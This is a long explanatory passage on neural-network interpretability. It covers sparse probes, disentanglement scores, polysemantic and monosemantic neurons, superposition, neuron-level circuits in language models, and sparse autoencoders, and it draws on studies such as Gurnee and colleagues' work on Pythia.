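For property A, the entropy is −(0.9 log₃ 0.9 + 0.1 log₃ 0.1) = 0.30, so its completeness is about 0.70, and B's is the same. But both properties depend mainly on coordinate 1, so its disentanglement is 0. The weighted average disentanglement is 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. Someone who looked only at the rows would think this basis suited both properties well.

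Disentanglement covers only labelled properties. Suppose the researcher has labels for A and for a third property, C, but not for B, and that C depends only on coordinate 3. Each coordinate then matters for only one labelled property, and overall disentanglement is a perfect 1. Adding labels for B lowers it to 0.52. Property A's completeness is 0.70 in both cases, because it depends only on A's row.

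The logarithms also make the scores hard to compare between experiments. A coordinate that matters equally for two properties scores 0 if the researcher tests two properties but 0.85 if the researcher tests 100. In a layer of 4,096 coordinates, a property spread evenly over 64 of them has a completeness of 0.5. The exponential of the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is easier to read because it gives an effective number of coordinates or properties. In the example, property A uses 1.4 coordinates and coordinate 1 is used for 2 properties.

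Eastwood and Williams tested their scores on computer-generated images of a teapot. The images varied in five ways (two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue), and several methods compressed each image into ten coordinates. With the lasso, principal component analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 for disentanglement and 0.32 for completeness. InfoGAN, a neural network trained to generate images from a few informative coordinates, scored 0.75 and 0.72. With random forests, which can use nonlinear relations, the scores for the same coordinates rose to 0.50 and 0.52 for principal component analysis, and to 0.91 and 0.87 for InfoGAN. The scores therefore depend on both the coordinates and the regression method.

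The two scores were close for every method in the lasso results, but this is weak evidence that they agree in general. The five properties varied independently, and the researchers had labels for everything that differed between the images. Nobody has labels for everything that varies in a language model's input text.

A property can have a low completeness score without being badly represented. InfoGAN's lowest score was 0.42, for the horizontal viewing angle. A full turn brings the teapot back to where it started, so no single coordinate can represent this angle without a sudden jump. InfoGAN used two coordinates that resembled a sine and a cosine, and a third that resembled a step. Days of the week or times of day might need several coordinates for the same reason.

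The choice of λ affects these scores less than it affects a count of coordinates. Eastwood and Williams chose the λ with the lowest validation error, which tends to let in irrelevant coordinates, but those coordinates have tiny weights that barely change the entropy. However, a property the probe predicts poorly also has small weights, so it contributes little to the disentanglement score even if the network represents it clearly but nonlinearly.

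Both scores measure prediction, not the effect of changing a coordinate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes them from selectivity, which requires that changing the most important coordinate for one concept doesn't affect how the model uses other concepts.

### Compound-word neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with excellent probe scores can be extremely polysemantic. They tested 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the Pythia language models. Many individual neurons almost perfectly separated a phrase from other word pairs that shared one of its words. But the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases in a much wider range of text.

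A neuron's strongest activations may not reveal that it responds to many different text fragments. One early neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many others, but on 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in *Schönheit*, "beauty". A researcher who read only those 20 examples might reasonably label it a neuron for German words about beauty.

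Gurnee and colleagues identified three neurons in the same layer that all fire on the phrase "social security". Each one also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But those other phrases are different for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

One neuron is nearly enough to detect "social security" when the negative examples all share a word with the phrase, but with ordinary text it takes about three.

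### Superposition or composition

If one coordinate predicts a property badly and three predict it well, the property may be a combination of simpler features, each with its own dedicated neuron, rather than something the layer represents in superposition. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this *composition* and distinguishes it from superposition with an example about coloured shapes, taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects. The table shows three ways to represent one object at a time with neurons that are either on or off.

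| Code | Neurons | Coordinates needed for "red" | Coordinates needed for "red square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| One neuron per colour and per shape | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| A different on-off pattern for each object | 4 | Usually no linear probe works | 4 |

In the code with 16 neurons, a probe for "red" adds up the neurons for the four red shapes and is perfectly accurate. Yet Olah argues that this code has no feature for red. The researcher chose the property, and the probe built it from narrower features. In the code with eight neurons, "red" has its own neuron, but a probe for "red square" has to combine two features. Only the code with four neurons uses superposition, and each of its neurons responds to many unrelated objects.

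A probe for athletes could work like the probe for red. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fired on the names of athletes from particular sports. Suppose a layer has one such neuron for each of ten equally common sports. A probe using the best single neuron would detect only 10 per cent of the athletes, while a probe using all ten would detect all of them. "Athlete" would then be a union of narrower features. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation on every token, they found that most responded to anything about their sport, not just players' names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

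Their example of an *intersection* is being a living female soccer player. They found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a model might well represent this property by combining those with a soccer neuron. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are alive, half are women and a fifth play soccer, all independently. The soccer neuron fires for 20 per cent of people, but only a quarter of those are living women. All three neurons are active together only for the 5 per cent who are living female soccer players. This assumes that the three neurons are in the same layer, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't study combinations across layers.

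Precision and recall help narrow down the explanation. In a union, each neuron has high precision and low recall, because it fires only on inputs with the property but misses most of them. In an intersection or superposition, each neuron has high recall and low precision. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

Researchers can also check which neurons are active at the same time.

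| | Inputs with the property | Inputs that activate only one of the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Union (athletes) | Usually activate one neuron | Also have the property |
| Intersection (living female soccer players) | Activate all the neurons | Have something recognisable in common, such as being about women |
| Superposition ("social security") | Activate all the neurons | Have nothing obvious in common |

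Co-activation distinguishes a union from an intersection or superposition, because in a union only one of the sport neurons fires for a typical athlete. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish the latter two from each other, since all the neurons fire together in both. Telling them apart requires examining the columns to see what else activates each neuron.

Checking which pairs of neurons fire together may also help distinguish composition from superposition. The neurons for "alive" and "female" often fire together on people who don't play soccer. But the "social security" neurons have almost no other phrases in common, so any two of them should rarely fire together on anything else. This evidence would only be suggestive, because a layer can mix composition with superposition.

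### Why superposition predicts supports of intermediate size

When a layer of neurons is in superposition, we should expect most properties to need more than one coordinate but far fewer than all of them. For example, we can choose 43,435 groups of three from 511 neurons so that no two groups share more than one neuron. Suppose each feature switches on the neurons in its own group, and only one feature is present at a time. A group's activations then sum to 3 when its feature is present and to at most 1 when any other feature is.

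A probe with three coordinates is therefore perfect for all 43,435 features, but no single neuron can identify any of them, because each neuron responds to 255 features. If each feature had a neuron to itself, the layer could represent only 511. Larger groups make features easier to tell apart, but the layer can then represent fewer features. With groups of seven, the sum would be 7 for the group's own feature and at most 1 for any other, but there could be no more than 6,205 groups. A compromise is therefore likely to use groups larger than one neuron but smaller than the whole layer.

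The scheme works less well when several features are present at once. Three other features could together activate all three neurons in a group, and the probe would then detect a feature that isn't there. Two-word phrases avoid this problem because only one can end at a given word. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect phrases in superposition. They expect less superposition for features that often occur together, and for subtle ones, such as whether a text is French, that have no sharp boundary between present and absent.

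A property's importance should also affect how many coordinates it needs. As features became rarer in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, they began to share directions, in order from least to most important. So in a layer of neurons, we might expect common and useful properties to need one coordinate and rarer ones to need several.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of this in the compound-word data. For each phrase, between one and five neurons usually predicted it noticeably better than the rest, though a long tail of other neurons still did fairly well. The best neurons also beat the best coordinates of the activations multiplied by a random matrix, so the small support was particular to the neuron basis. As they added neurons to a probe, its test loss fell steadily and then stopped improving at a point that, they suggest, may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

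The model may use more neurons for a feature than the smallest k with good accuracy, because extra neurons can widen the gap between the sums for phrases with and without the property. A probe needs only some gap, but a wide one makes the feature more reliable for later layers. A support of three or five neurons is not by itself evidence of superposition, because unions and intersections also produce supports of this size.

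### What counts as one feature

Whether a column is clean depends on what counts as one feature, and Elhage and colleagues describe problems with each of the obvious definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then "academic citation, English dialogue, HTTP request or Korean" is a single feature, and the neuron that responds to all four is monosemantic. Every other neuron would be monosemantic too, so the word would not distinguish between neurons. If a feature must be something people can recognise, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people do not yet understand, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that matters for protein folding.

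Their preferred definition, a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, avoids both problems. But it doesn't help someone classify a particular neuron, because nobody can train the larger network to check.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to dice and poetry, from *faceted* neurons, which respond to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. One can cluster the texts that activate a neuron and look for a common theme, but they admit that deciding whether two clusters share a meaning is subjective.

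A broader definition of a feature tends to make columns look better and rows look worse. If "sport" is one feature, a neuron that responds to both tennis and football is monosemantic. But a probe for "sport" needs many coordinates if the layer has a separate neuron for each sport. If tennis and football are two features, each may need only one coordinate, but a neuron that responds to both is polysemantic. A researcher who chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore make either the rows or the columns look better.

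A network's features may also match human categories only loosely. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the largest model they studied (6.9 billion parameters) that fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The French-language neurons they found also fire on French names in English text, and many neurons for programming languages don't fire on comments in the code. These exceptions could mean that a neuron is slightly polysemantic, or that it represents a single feature that has no common word.

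Rare features are a practical difficulty even with an agreed definition. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in every 10 million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where it should not fire. This is more efficient than random sampling, but it can't rule out every other feature the neuron might respond to.

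Some formal definitions avoid the question by assuming a list of concepts. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, assign every input to exactly one concept and call a neuron monosemantic if all the inputs that activate it belong to the same concept. This is precise, but a French contract would have to count as either French or a contract, and whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on which concepts are on the list.

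Jermyn and colleagues could measure columns directly because they had created the features themselves. They activated one feature at a time, then divided a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features. A neuron that responds equally to two features and no others scores 0.5, and they called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates had the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so a network's loss does not indicate how many of its neurons are monosemantic.

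There is no agreed measure of monosemanticity for real networks. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that existing scores need either labels for the concepts or a second model to measure whether the inputs that activate a latent are similar. The choice of second model makes a large difference. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 when measured with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3, and latents consistently scored as more monosemantic with CLIP.

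Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither. For pairs of images that activate a latent, it measures how many other active latents they share, as a proportion of all the latents active on either image. On latents from DINOv3, it mostly agreed with the older similarity score. One exception involved a latent that responded to islands and musical instruments and another that responded to a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food. The new score rated the second latent worse (0.05 against 0.12), while the older one rated it better.

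The new score seems right here, but it measures how similar the images are overall, not whether they share one feature. A latent that responds only to the colour red, on cars, flowers and flags, could score badly because those images have little else in common, while one that responds to both forks and napkins could score well because both appear on dinner tables.

### From sparse to monosemantic

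A sparse probe for a property does not show that the coordinates it uses are monosemantic, though people sometimes infer this and conclude that the embedding is interpretable. Those coordinates may also respond to other things, as the compound-word neurons do, and the probe's accuracy can't rule this out.

Sparse activations don't guarantee one property per neuron either. Bricken and colleagues found neurons that mixed properties even in networks where only one neuron could be active at a time. They suggest, though, that the squared error used to train sparse autoencoders doesn't reward mixed coordinates as a language model's loss can, so sparsity may separate properties better in a learned basis than it did in the networks' own neurons.

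Yan and colleagues use low correlation between activations as a proxy for monosemanticity. In one experiment, they measure this correlation by the cosine similarity between a layer's activation vectors for different inputs. Cosine similarity alone can't measure monosemanticity, because rotating all the vectors together mixes their coordinates but leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

Sparsity is still useful evidence, though the test is better at ruling out a monosemantic neuron than at establishing one. If a neuron fires exactly when a property is present, a probe using that neuron alone will be perfect. So if no single neuron in a layer predicts French well, the layer has no dedicated French neuron, although it may have neurons for narrower features such as French nouns.

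A sparse probe that performs well is also some evidence for a monosemantic neuron, especially if probes in random bases do much worse and the negative examples are varied. And it narrows a layer of thousands of neurons to a few that someone can check by hand. That checking is most of the work of establishing monosemanticity, but without the probe it would be hard to know which neurons to check first.

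Theory gives some reason to expect that clean neurons exist. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that under suitable conditions, individual neurons recover individual variables that generated the data. If this happens in two networks, their cleanest neurons should match. The paper tested this by giving each neuron an automatic interpretability score and measuring the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Neurons with higher scores had closer matches in all twelve comparisons between four image models. The relation was weaker in three small language models, and also appeared between the visual areas of two macaques.

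This is encouraging, but the interpretability score is only a stand-in for whether a neuron has recovered a real variable, which nobody can observe in natural data. The result is also about differences between neurons, so it doesn't show what proportion of them are clean.

### From monosemantic to interpretable

A monosemantic coordinate is interpretable only if a person can recognise its feature, and features without a familiar name may be common. Bricken and colleagues set a higher standard for a useful decomposition. People should be able to describe when each coordinate is active, on varied inputs and not just typical ones, and how it affects later layers. The two descriptions should be consistent. Together, the coordinates should also account for a substantial part of what the layer does.

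A probe for a property of the input doesn't test any of these fully. A coordinate's effects on the output can reveal more, as an example from Gurnee and colleagues shows. Some neurons always fire on punctuation that ends a sentence. Their output weights make most capitalised words more likely and most lower-case words less likely, which suggests that they help the model start the next sentence. But they also raise the probability of a few lower-case words, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", that often follow a full stop in web addresses, so the neurons probably help with addresses too.

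The requirement that the coordinates account for much of the layer is the hardest to meet with sparse probes. Even if a hundred properties each had one clean coordinate in a layer of 4,096, the other 3,996 could still be impossible to understand. But someone who wants to monitor a single property doesn't need to understand the whole layer, so one coordinate that is reliable on varied text is still valuable to them.

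## What the test has found in networks' own neurons

One of the best-known interpretable neurons comes from a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews for *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). The network was trained to predict the next byte of text, which is usually the next character. It was an LSTM, a type common before transformers. An LSTM reads a text from left to right and updates a list of numbers, its state, after every step. Its state had 4,096 of these numbers, or units, in this network. The last part of each update acts on every unit separately, so the basis is privileged.

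The researchers used the network's state at the end of a review as the review's embedding and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the review was positive. They chose an L1 penalty because it worked better than ridge with very few labelled reviews, as one would expect from Ng's theorem if only a few units are relevant. They then looked at how much each unit contributed to the predictions and found one that closely tracked sentiment.

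A single cut-off on this unit correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews in the test set, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe using all 4,096 units. The smallest sufficient k is therefore 1 for any tolerance ε of at least 0.58 percentage points. The unit also affects the text the network generates. When Radford and colleagues held it at a positive value during generation, the reviews were positive, and when they held it at a negative value, the reviews were mostly negative, though some included a favourable sentence.

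The small difference in accuracy shows only that this one unit is enough for good predictions. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that the unit holds almost all the network's information about sentiment, but the other 4,095 units could contain the same information.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by deleting the sentiment neuron and fitting a new probe to the remaining neurons. They report accuracies on IMDB and three sets of short reviews.

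| Units in the probe | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points. On short reviews, the neuron alone was about three points less accurate than the full set, so sentiment looks sparser on IMDB than elsewhere.

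Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted probes to 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews. They rightly conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the neuron. But the neuron is still unusual, since it takes around 100 random neurons to match it. A few other neurons were nearly as accurate on their own, which is a better reason to doubt that it is unique. Still, one neuron stands out in the plot of the probe's weights, both in the original network and in a second one that Donnelly and Roegiest trained, where its sign was reversed.

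It is also unclear whether the property is the sentiment of the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, and the accuracy of the probe using all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, one extra word hardly changed accuracy, but ten reduced it to 50.30 per cent. The final state therefore depends heavily on the last few words. A probe fitted to the average state over the review was less affected by the added words, but more of its units had large weights. So how sparse sentiment appears depends partly on how one turns a sequence of states into a single embedding.

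### From one property to many

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to linguistic properties in networks for translation and language modelling. They fitted elastic-net probes and ranked neurons by the probes' weights. To check the ranking, they ablated neurons and measured how well the network still did its own task. They also ranked neurons without labels, by how strongly their activations correlated with those of neurons in other networks.

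An elastic-net probe keeps near-copies of a neuron together, so its number of non-zero weights is a poor measure of how few neurons would be enough. Gurnee and colleagues measured the number of neurons needed more directly, in transformers. They used seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family made by the research group EleutherAI. All seven learned from the same text in the same order, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size. The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest 524,288.

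The probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no properties in ten groups. Some were properties of a whole passage, such as its language, the programming language of a source file or the collection a document came from. Others were properties of single tokens, such as part of speech, verb tense, capitalisation or position inside a mathematical formula. The probes also covered two-word phrases and facts about people, such as occupation and political party.

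To study the effect of model size, they used adaptive thresholding to reduce the number of neurons used in each layer from 256 to one. For each property, they took the best layer's F1 score on held-out texts, then averaged these scores within each group of properties. Choosing the best layer after seeing the held-out scores slightly favours the larger models, which have up to 32 layers to choose from, compared with six in the smallest.

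### Early layers and middle layers

The polysemantic neurons for phrases such as "social security" were in the early layers. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that each seemed to respond to one broad property of the text.

They looked for more evidence of superposition in the weights of the early layers. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a function similar to the ReLU. A strongly negative bias keeps the neuron inactive unless its input is large, which can filter out interference from other features.

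A small example shows why more superposition would require larger weights and biases. Suppose we store n features in two dimensions, as points evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, and only one feature is present at a time. Each feature has one neuron, which takes the stored point as input. The neuron for the feature that is present receives α², and the neurons for the two neighbouring features receive α² cos(2π/n). For the present feature's neuron to output 1 and its neighbours 0, the bias must be −α² cos(2π/n) and α² must equal 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)). Going from five features to 50 increases the radius from 1.2 to 11.3 and changes the bias from −0.45 to −126.

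Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in all seven models. The values were much more extreme in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest, as the construction predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because something else could also cause large weights in early layers. The construction also has as many neurons as features, so it describes superposition in the residual stream and not among the neurons.

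The middle-layer neurons are the study's best candidates for monosemantic neurons. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in code in other languages that use the same word. Others respond to French text or to US patent documents. A word-by-word check showed that the French neuron does not respond only to nouns.

The importance of such neurons varies greatly with model size. In the smallest model, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent. In the largest, which has 43 times as many neurons, ablating one neuron raised it by only 0.2 per cent, perhaps because other neurons carry similar information. A single neuron can therefore be an excellent predictor of French while contributing very little to how the model handles French.

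### Larger models are not always sparser

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to predict a property. The number fell with model size for programming languages and facts about people, but hardly changed for parts of speech and two-word phrases. A few simple properties of the text itself needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes that act in opposite directions. A larger model learns rarer features, so it may have a neuron for a fact that a small model doesn't represent. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need three neurons instead of one, although each would be easier to interpret precisely. So a higher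 k in a larger model does not show that its neurons are harder to understand.

Some properties were not sparse at all, most clearly whether a factual statement is false. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues think the probe was detecting a general reaction to unexpected words, not falsehood. To save computation, they had first discarded all but the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest class-mean differences, so accuracy may have stopped improving there because the probe had no more neurons to use.

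Word prefixes and suffixes were not represented sparsely either, although a dense probe predicted them fairly well. The paper's explanation is that a single token's embedding already contains this information, so later neurons don't need to compute it.

### How far the neuron basis explains the result

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons predicted two-word phrases better than random directions did, in a comparison close to the rotated-basis control. They ran it on four early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. They took the 100 neurons with the largest class-mean differences, fitted a separate probe to each, and kept the 50 best scores. They then repeated the procedure on activations multiplied by a random matrix and averaged the results over five such matrices.

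The matrices were not exact rotations, but this hardly matters for probes that use one coordinate, because each new coordinate is still a random direction. Gurnee and colleagues note that the comparison probably understates the advantage of neurons. The probes only had to distinguish a phrase from other phrases that shared a word with it, and differences in the surrounding text could have helped the random directions.

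The more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only phrases in early layers. For the full set of properties, the baseline was a probe on k random directions. This baseline is much easier to beat, because the sparse probe uses the best k neurons in a layer, while the baseline uses k directions without selecting the best ones. In the earlier example with 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one random direction explains 1 per cent of the variance on average, but the best of 100 explains about 7 per cent. The French and Go neurons may well be far better than the best direction in a random basis, but a comparison with k unselected directions can't show this.

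### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

Regression shows which neurons predict a property of the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how few neurons a model needs to produce a particular output. Researchers call these neurons and the connections between them a *circuit*.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 neurons. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The procedure for finding and testing a circuit was as follows:

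1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the scores of the two verbs.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest estimated contributions.
4. On 40 new pairs, replace every other neuron's activation with its average and measure the difference in scores again.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the normal difference that remains when only the circuit is intact. *Completeness* is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated, so a low value is better. Suppose the correct verb normally leads by 4 points and has no lead when every neuron is set to its average value. If the lead is 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.05.

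About 200 neurons, an average of about six per layer, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. The attention layers, which move information between words, kept working normally, so the 200 neurons didn't perform the task by themselves.

Earlier studies that compared neurons with sparse autoencoders treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as the neurons. (An MLP layer is the part of a transformer that contains the neurons.) Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, immediately after the nonlinearity, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. The output is a linear mixture of these activations, so a single active neuron generally changes all 4,096 of the output's coordinates. The output also has no nonlinearity of its own, and so no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues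 found a similar difference in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

This is strong evidence that neurons are a better basis for circuits than the layer's output. It doesn't fully test whether the neurons' axes are special, because the activations also have more coordinates than the output. Repeating the search on rotated activations would separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the number of coordinates.

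The number of neurons also depends on how one estimates their contributions. The standard method, *integrated gradients*, gradually changes a neuron's activation from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one. It averages the gradient of the score difference along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. With this method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

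A newer method, *RelP*, treats parts of the model as constant when it computes the gradient, including the attention pattern and the normalisation. This makes the model nearly linear around one input. Each MLP layer still contains a product of two linear terms, which would double the computed contributions. For example, if the output is 3x times 5x, then at x = 1 the output is 15 but the gradient times x is 30. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient at each such product. With RelP, neurons did as well as SAE latents, and the finding that 200 neurons were enough also came from using RelP. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to select the neurons and tested every circuit on the unmodified model, so a mistaken estimate could make a circuit look too large but not too small.

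### What the neurons in a circuit respond to

A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons may still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in five groups changed the model's answer in ways that fit the groups' supposed roles. For instance, weakening the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

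Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. This is better evidence about the neuron's function than a probe could provide.

But the 23 neurons are only 9 per cent of the circuit, and even these don't match their groups exactly. One of the "Dallas" neurons, according to its description, responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". A neuron can therefore have a clear role in one answer without representing the concept that the answer requires. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

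### Whether the same neurons recur

A network might also use different neurons for different inputs to the same task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated contributions. They defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected for at least half of the examples.

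These shared neurons made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's selection. In the model with the fewest neurons, that would be roughly 900 of the 23,000 or so neurons selected for each example. Random selections would produce practically no neurons shared by half the examples. But when the threshold was raised from half the examples to 85 per cent, almost no shared neurons remained.

The shared neurons were nevertheless specific to their task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on the estimation method. The exception was one task whose accuracy did not change when its own circuit was ablated. Li and Subramani found the opposite pattern when they selected whole MLP layers and attention heads instead of neurons. The same parts recurred in most examples, but ablating a task's own circuit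 reduced accuracy by only 1 to 5 points more than ablating another's. SAE latents behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them.

These results are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used sentences built from a few templates, so similar neurons could be useful each time. Li and Subramani's tasks were more varied, and even their smallest selection, 1 per cent of all neurons, was more than ten times the size of the verb circuit. Many of those neurons may have made only small contributions that varied from one example to the next. A useful follow-up would check whether the 200 most important neurons recur when the sentences don't follow a template.

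Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends on the estimation method. For the same task, the circuits from RelP and from a version of integrated gradients had an average overlap of 0.16, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 1,000 neurons each with that overlap share only about 276. Different sets of neurons can evidently pass similar tests, just as different sparse probes can predict a property equally well.

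### Enough is not the same as necessary

A set of neurons can be enough for a task without being necessary for it, and the results for neurons differ most on this point.

| Neurons | Are they enough? | What happens without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron | Almost, for predicting sentiment on IMDB | A refitted probe loses at most 0.66 points |
| French neuron, smallest Pythia model | For recognising French, apparently | Loss on French rises by 8% |
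| French neuron, largest Pythia model | For recognising French, apparently | Loss on French rises by 0.2% |
| About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, for verb agreement, with attention intact | The preference for the correct verb almost disappears |

The first row describes removal from a probe, and the others describe removal from the network itself. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that a probe can use other units in place of the sentiment neuron. They didn't test whether the network would write differently without that neuron, and the generated reviews suggest that it might.

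A neuron that is sufficient for reading a property from a network is useful for that purpose even if other neurons duplicate it. Removing a behaviour, or being sure of its cause, requires neurons that are also necessary. The verb circuit is the only case in the table that comes close to being both sufficient and necessary, and it has about 200 neurons rather than one.

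## What the test has found in bases learned to be sparse

Besides testing a network's own neurons, researchers can rewrite an embedding in new coordinates, trained so that only a few are active on any input, and check whether properties become easier to read from them.

### Properties of everyday objects

Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, made this comparison for word embeddings. Their dense text embeddings had 1,000 coordinates. Their dense image embeddings, made by running an image network on about 1,000 pictures for each word, had 6,144. They also joined the two kinds. They then converted each embedding into a sparse, non-negative one with 200 or 1,000 coordinates.

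The properties came from people who had listed what they knew about 541 everyday things, such as that an apple is red, has seeds and grows on trees. For each property, Derby and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, not an L1 penalty. Accuracy was similar for dense and sparse embeddings. With one combination of text and images, the average F1 score was 0.376 for the dense version and 0.388 for the sparse one.

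For each property, Derby and colleagues took the 20 weights with the largest absolute values, sorted them, and averaged the sorted lists over all properties. The dense embedding's average list was fairly flat, while the sparse embedding's began with a few very large weights and then fell steeply. The researchers concluded that the sparse embedding stores each property in a few coordinates, and so is closer to how people describe things.

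This is a reasonable way to look for interpretable coordinates. A ridge penalty doesn't favour any particular axes, so it can't create the concentration by itself. But the dense embedding in the plot had 7,144 coordinates and the sparse one had 200, and this difference affects the curves. If the weights were random numbers, the largest would typically be about 1.8 times the twentieth largest among 200 coordinates, but only about 1.3 times among 7,144. Derby and colleagues report similar results for their other pairs, but in every pair the dense embedding had at least five times as many coordinates.

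A second test avoids this problem. For each property, the researchers found the single coordinate in each embedding that correlated best with it. The sparse embedding had the better coordinate 63.2 per cent of the time, and 81.1 per cent after they reduced the dense embedding to the same number of coordinates. This is good evidence that the sparse coordinates match human properties better, although some of the advantage may be due to chance. The researchers had tuned the sparse embeddings to be 97 per cent zeros, like the table of properties, and two columns that are mostly zeros can correlate strongly if a few non-zero entries happen to coincide. Randomly shuffled sparse columns would have been a useful control.

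### Two penalties called λ

The sparse word embeddings came from the same objective as a standard SAE, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with the sparse embedding as z. Derby and colleagues searched for the best z for each word. An SAE instead learns an *encoder*, which computes z from the original embedding x in one step, and a *decoder*, which rebuilds the embedding as x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

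where f is a function such as the ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent.

The directions need a fixed or limited length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every entry of z and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave x̂ unchanged without making z sparser.

An experiment that fits an L1 probe to SAE latents can therefore involve two different λs.

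| | λ in the SAE | λ in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies | The activations z | The probe's weights w |
| Needs labels | No | Yes, for one property |
| Effect of a larger λ | Fewer latents active on each input | Fewer latents used to predict the property |
| Changes the coordinates themselves | Yes | No |

Making an SAE sparser doesn't necessarily make its representation of a property sparser. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with different numbers of active latents and found that probes worked better on those with more. The total number of latents made little difference.

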